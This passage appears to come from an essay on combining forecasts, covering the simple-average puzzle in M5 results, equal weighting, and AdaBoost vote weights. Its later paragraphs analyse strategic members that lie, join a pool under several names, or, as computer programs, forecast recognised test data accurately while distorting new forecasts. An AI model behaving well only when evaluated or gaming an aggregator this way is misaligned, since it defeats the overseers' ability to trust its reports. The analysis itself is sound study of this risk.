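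*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) combined 15 expert forecasts from M5, a competition to predict retail sales. For the most aggregated series, the simple mean had an error of 0.114, compared with 0.220 for the best expert and 0.494 for a stacking method. The paper's method, which limits how far the weights can move, did slightly better than the mean, at 0.111. Stacking therefore does not guarantee a good blend when the weights are hard to learn.

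The puzzle doesn't always appear. *Time Series Embedding and Combination of Forecasts* (2025) reports that a learned combination ranked ahead of the simple average on the main survey of US forecasters. *The Simulacrum* (2026) still treats the puzzle as a problem. It trains a neural network on artificial series, for which the right weights are known, and uses it to estimate the weights for real series.

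Equal weights remove both a strategic member's reward for accuracy and its penalty for lying. In a pool of 15, D can lower the average by only about 0.03 by changing its report from 0.5 to 0.01, and a record of accuracy does not increase that power. But D can do this in every round, because it has no distortion budget to use up, and it can gain more influence by entering the pool under several names.

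### Members with no stake in their votes

AdaBoost's rules gain nothing from their vote weights. The weak learner fits each rule to the weighted examples, and the rule doesn't change afterward, so it can't wait for a better time to act or try to regain lost weight. Experiments with boosting therefore provide no evidence about whether members that care about their weight would end up in control.

The training-error bound applies to such members because it holds for any source of rules. But it requires examples with known answers that AdaBoost can present repeatedly with different weights. An aggregator that forecasts tomorrow's rain gets one report from each member before the outcome, and members cannot honestly forecast that day again once they know whether it rained. If the members are computer programs, the aggregator could test them on past data, but a program that recognised the data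 could forecast it accurately and still distort its forecasts of new events.

The way boosting assigns votes can also remove a protection that a market has. If C and D give identical answers on every training example and AdaBoost adds D first, C's error on the reweighted examples is one half, so C gets no votes to offset a false answer from D on a new input. Under Bayes' rule, C would have kept its share of the weight and gained on D as soon as D began to lie.
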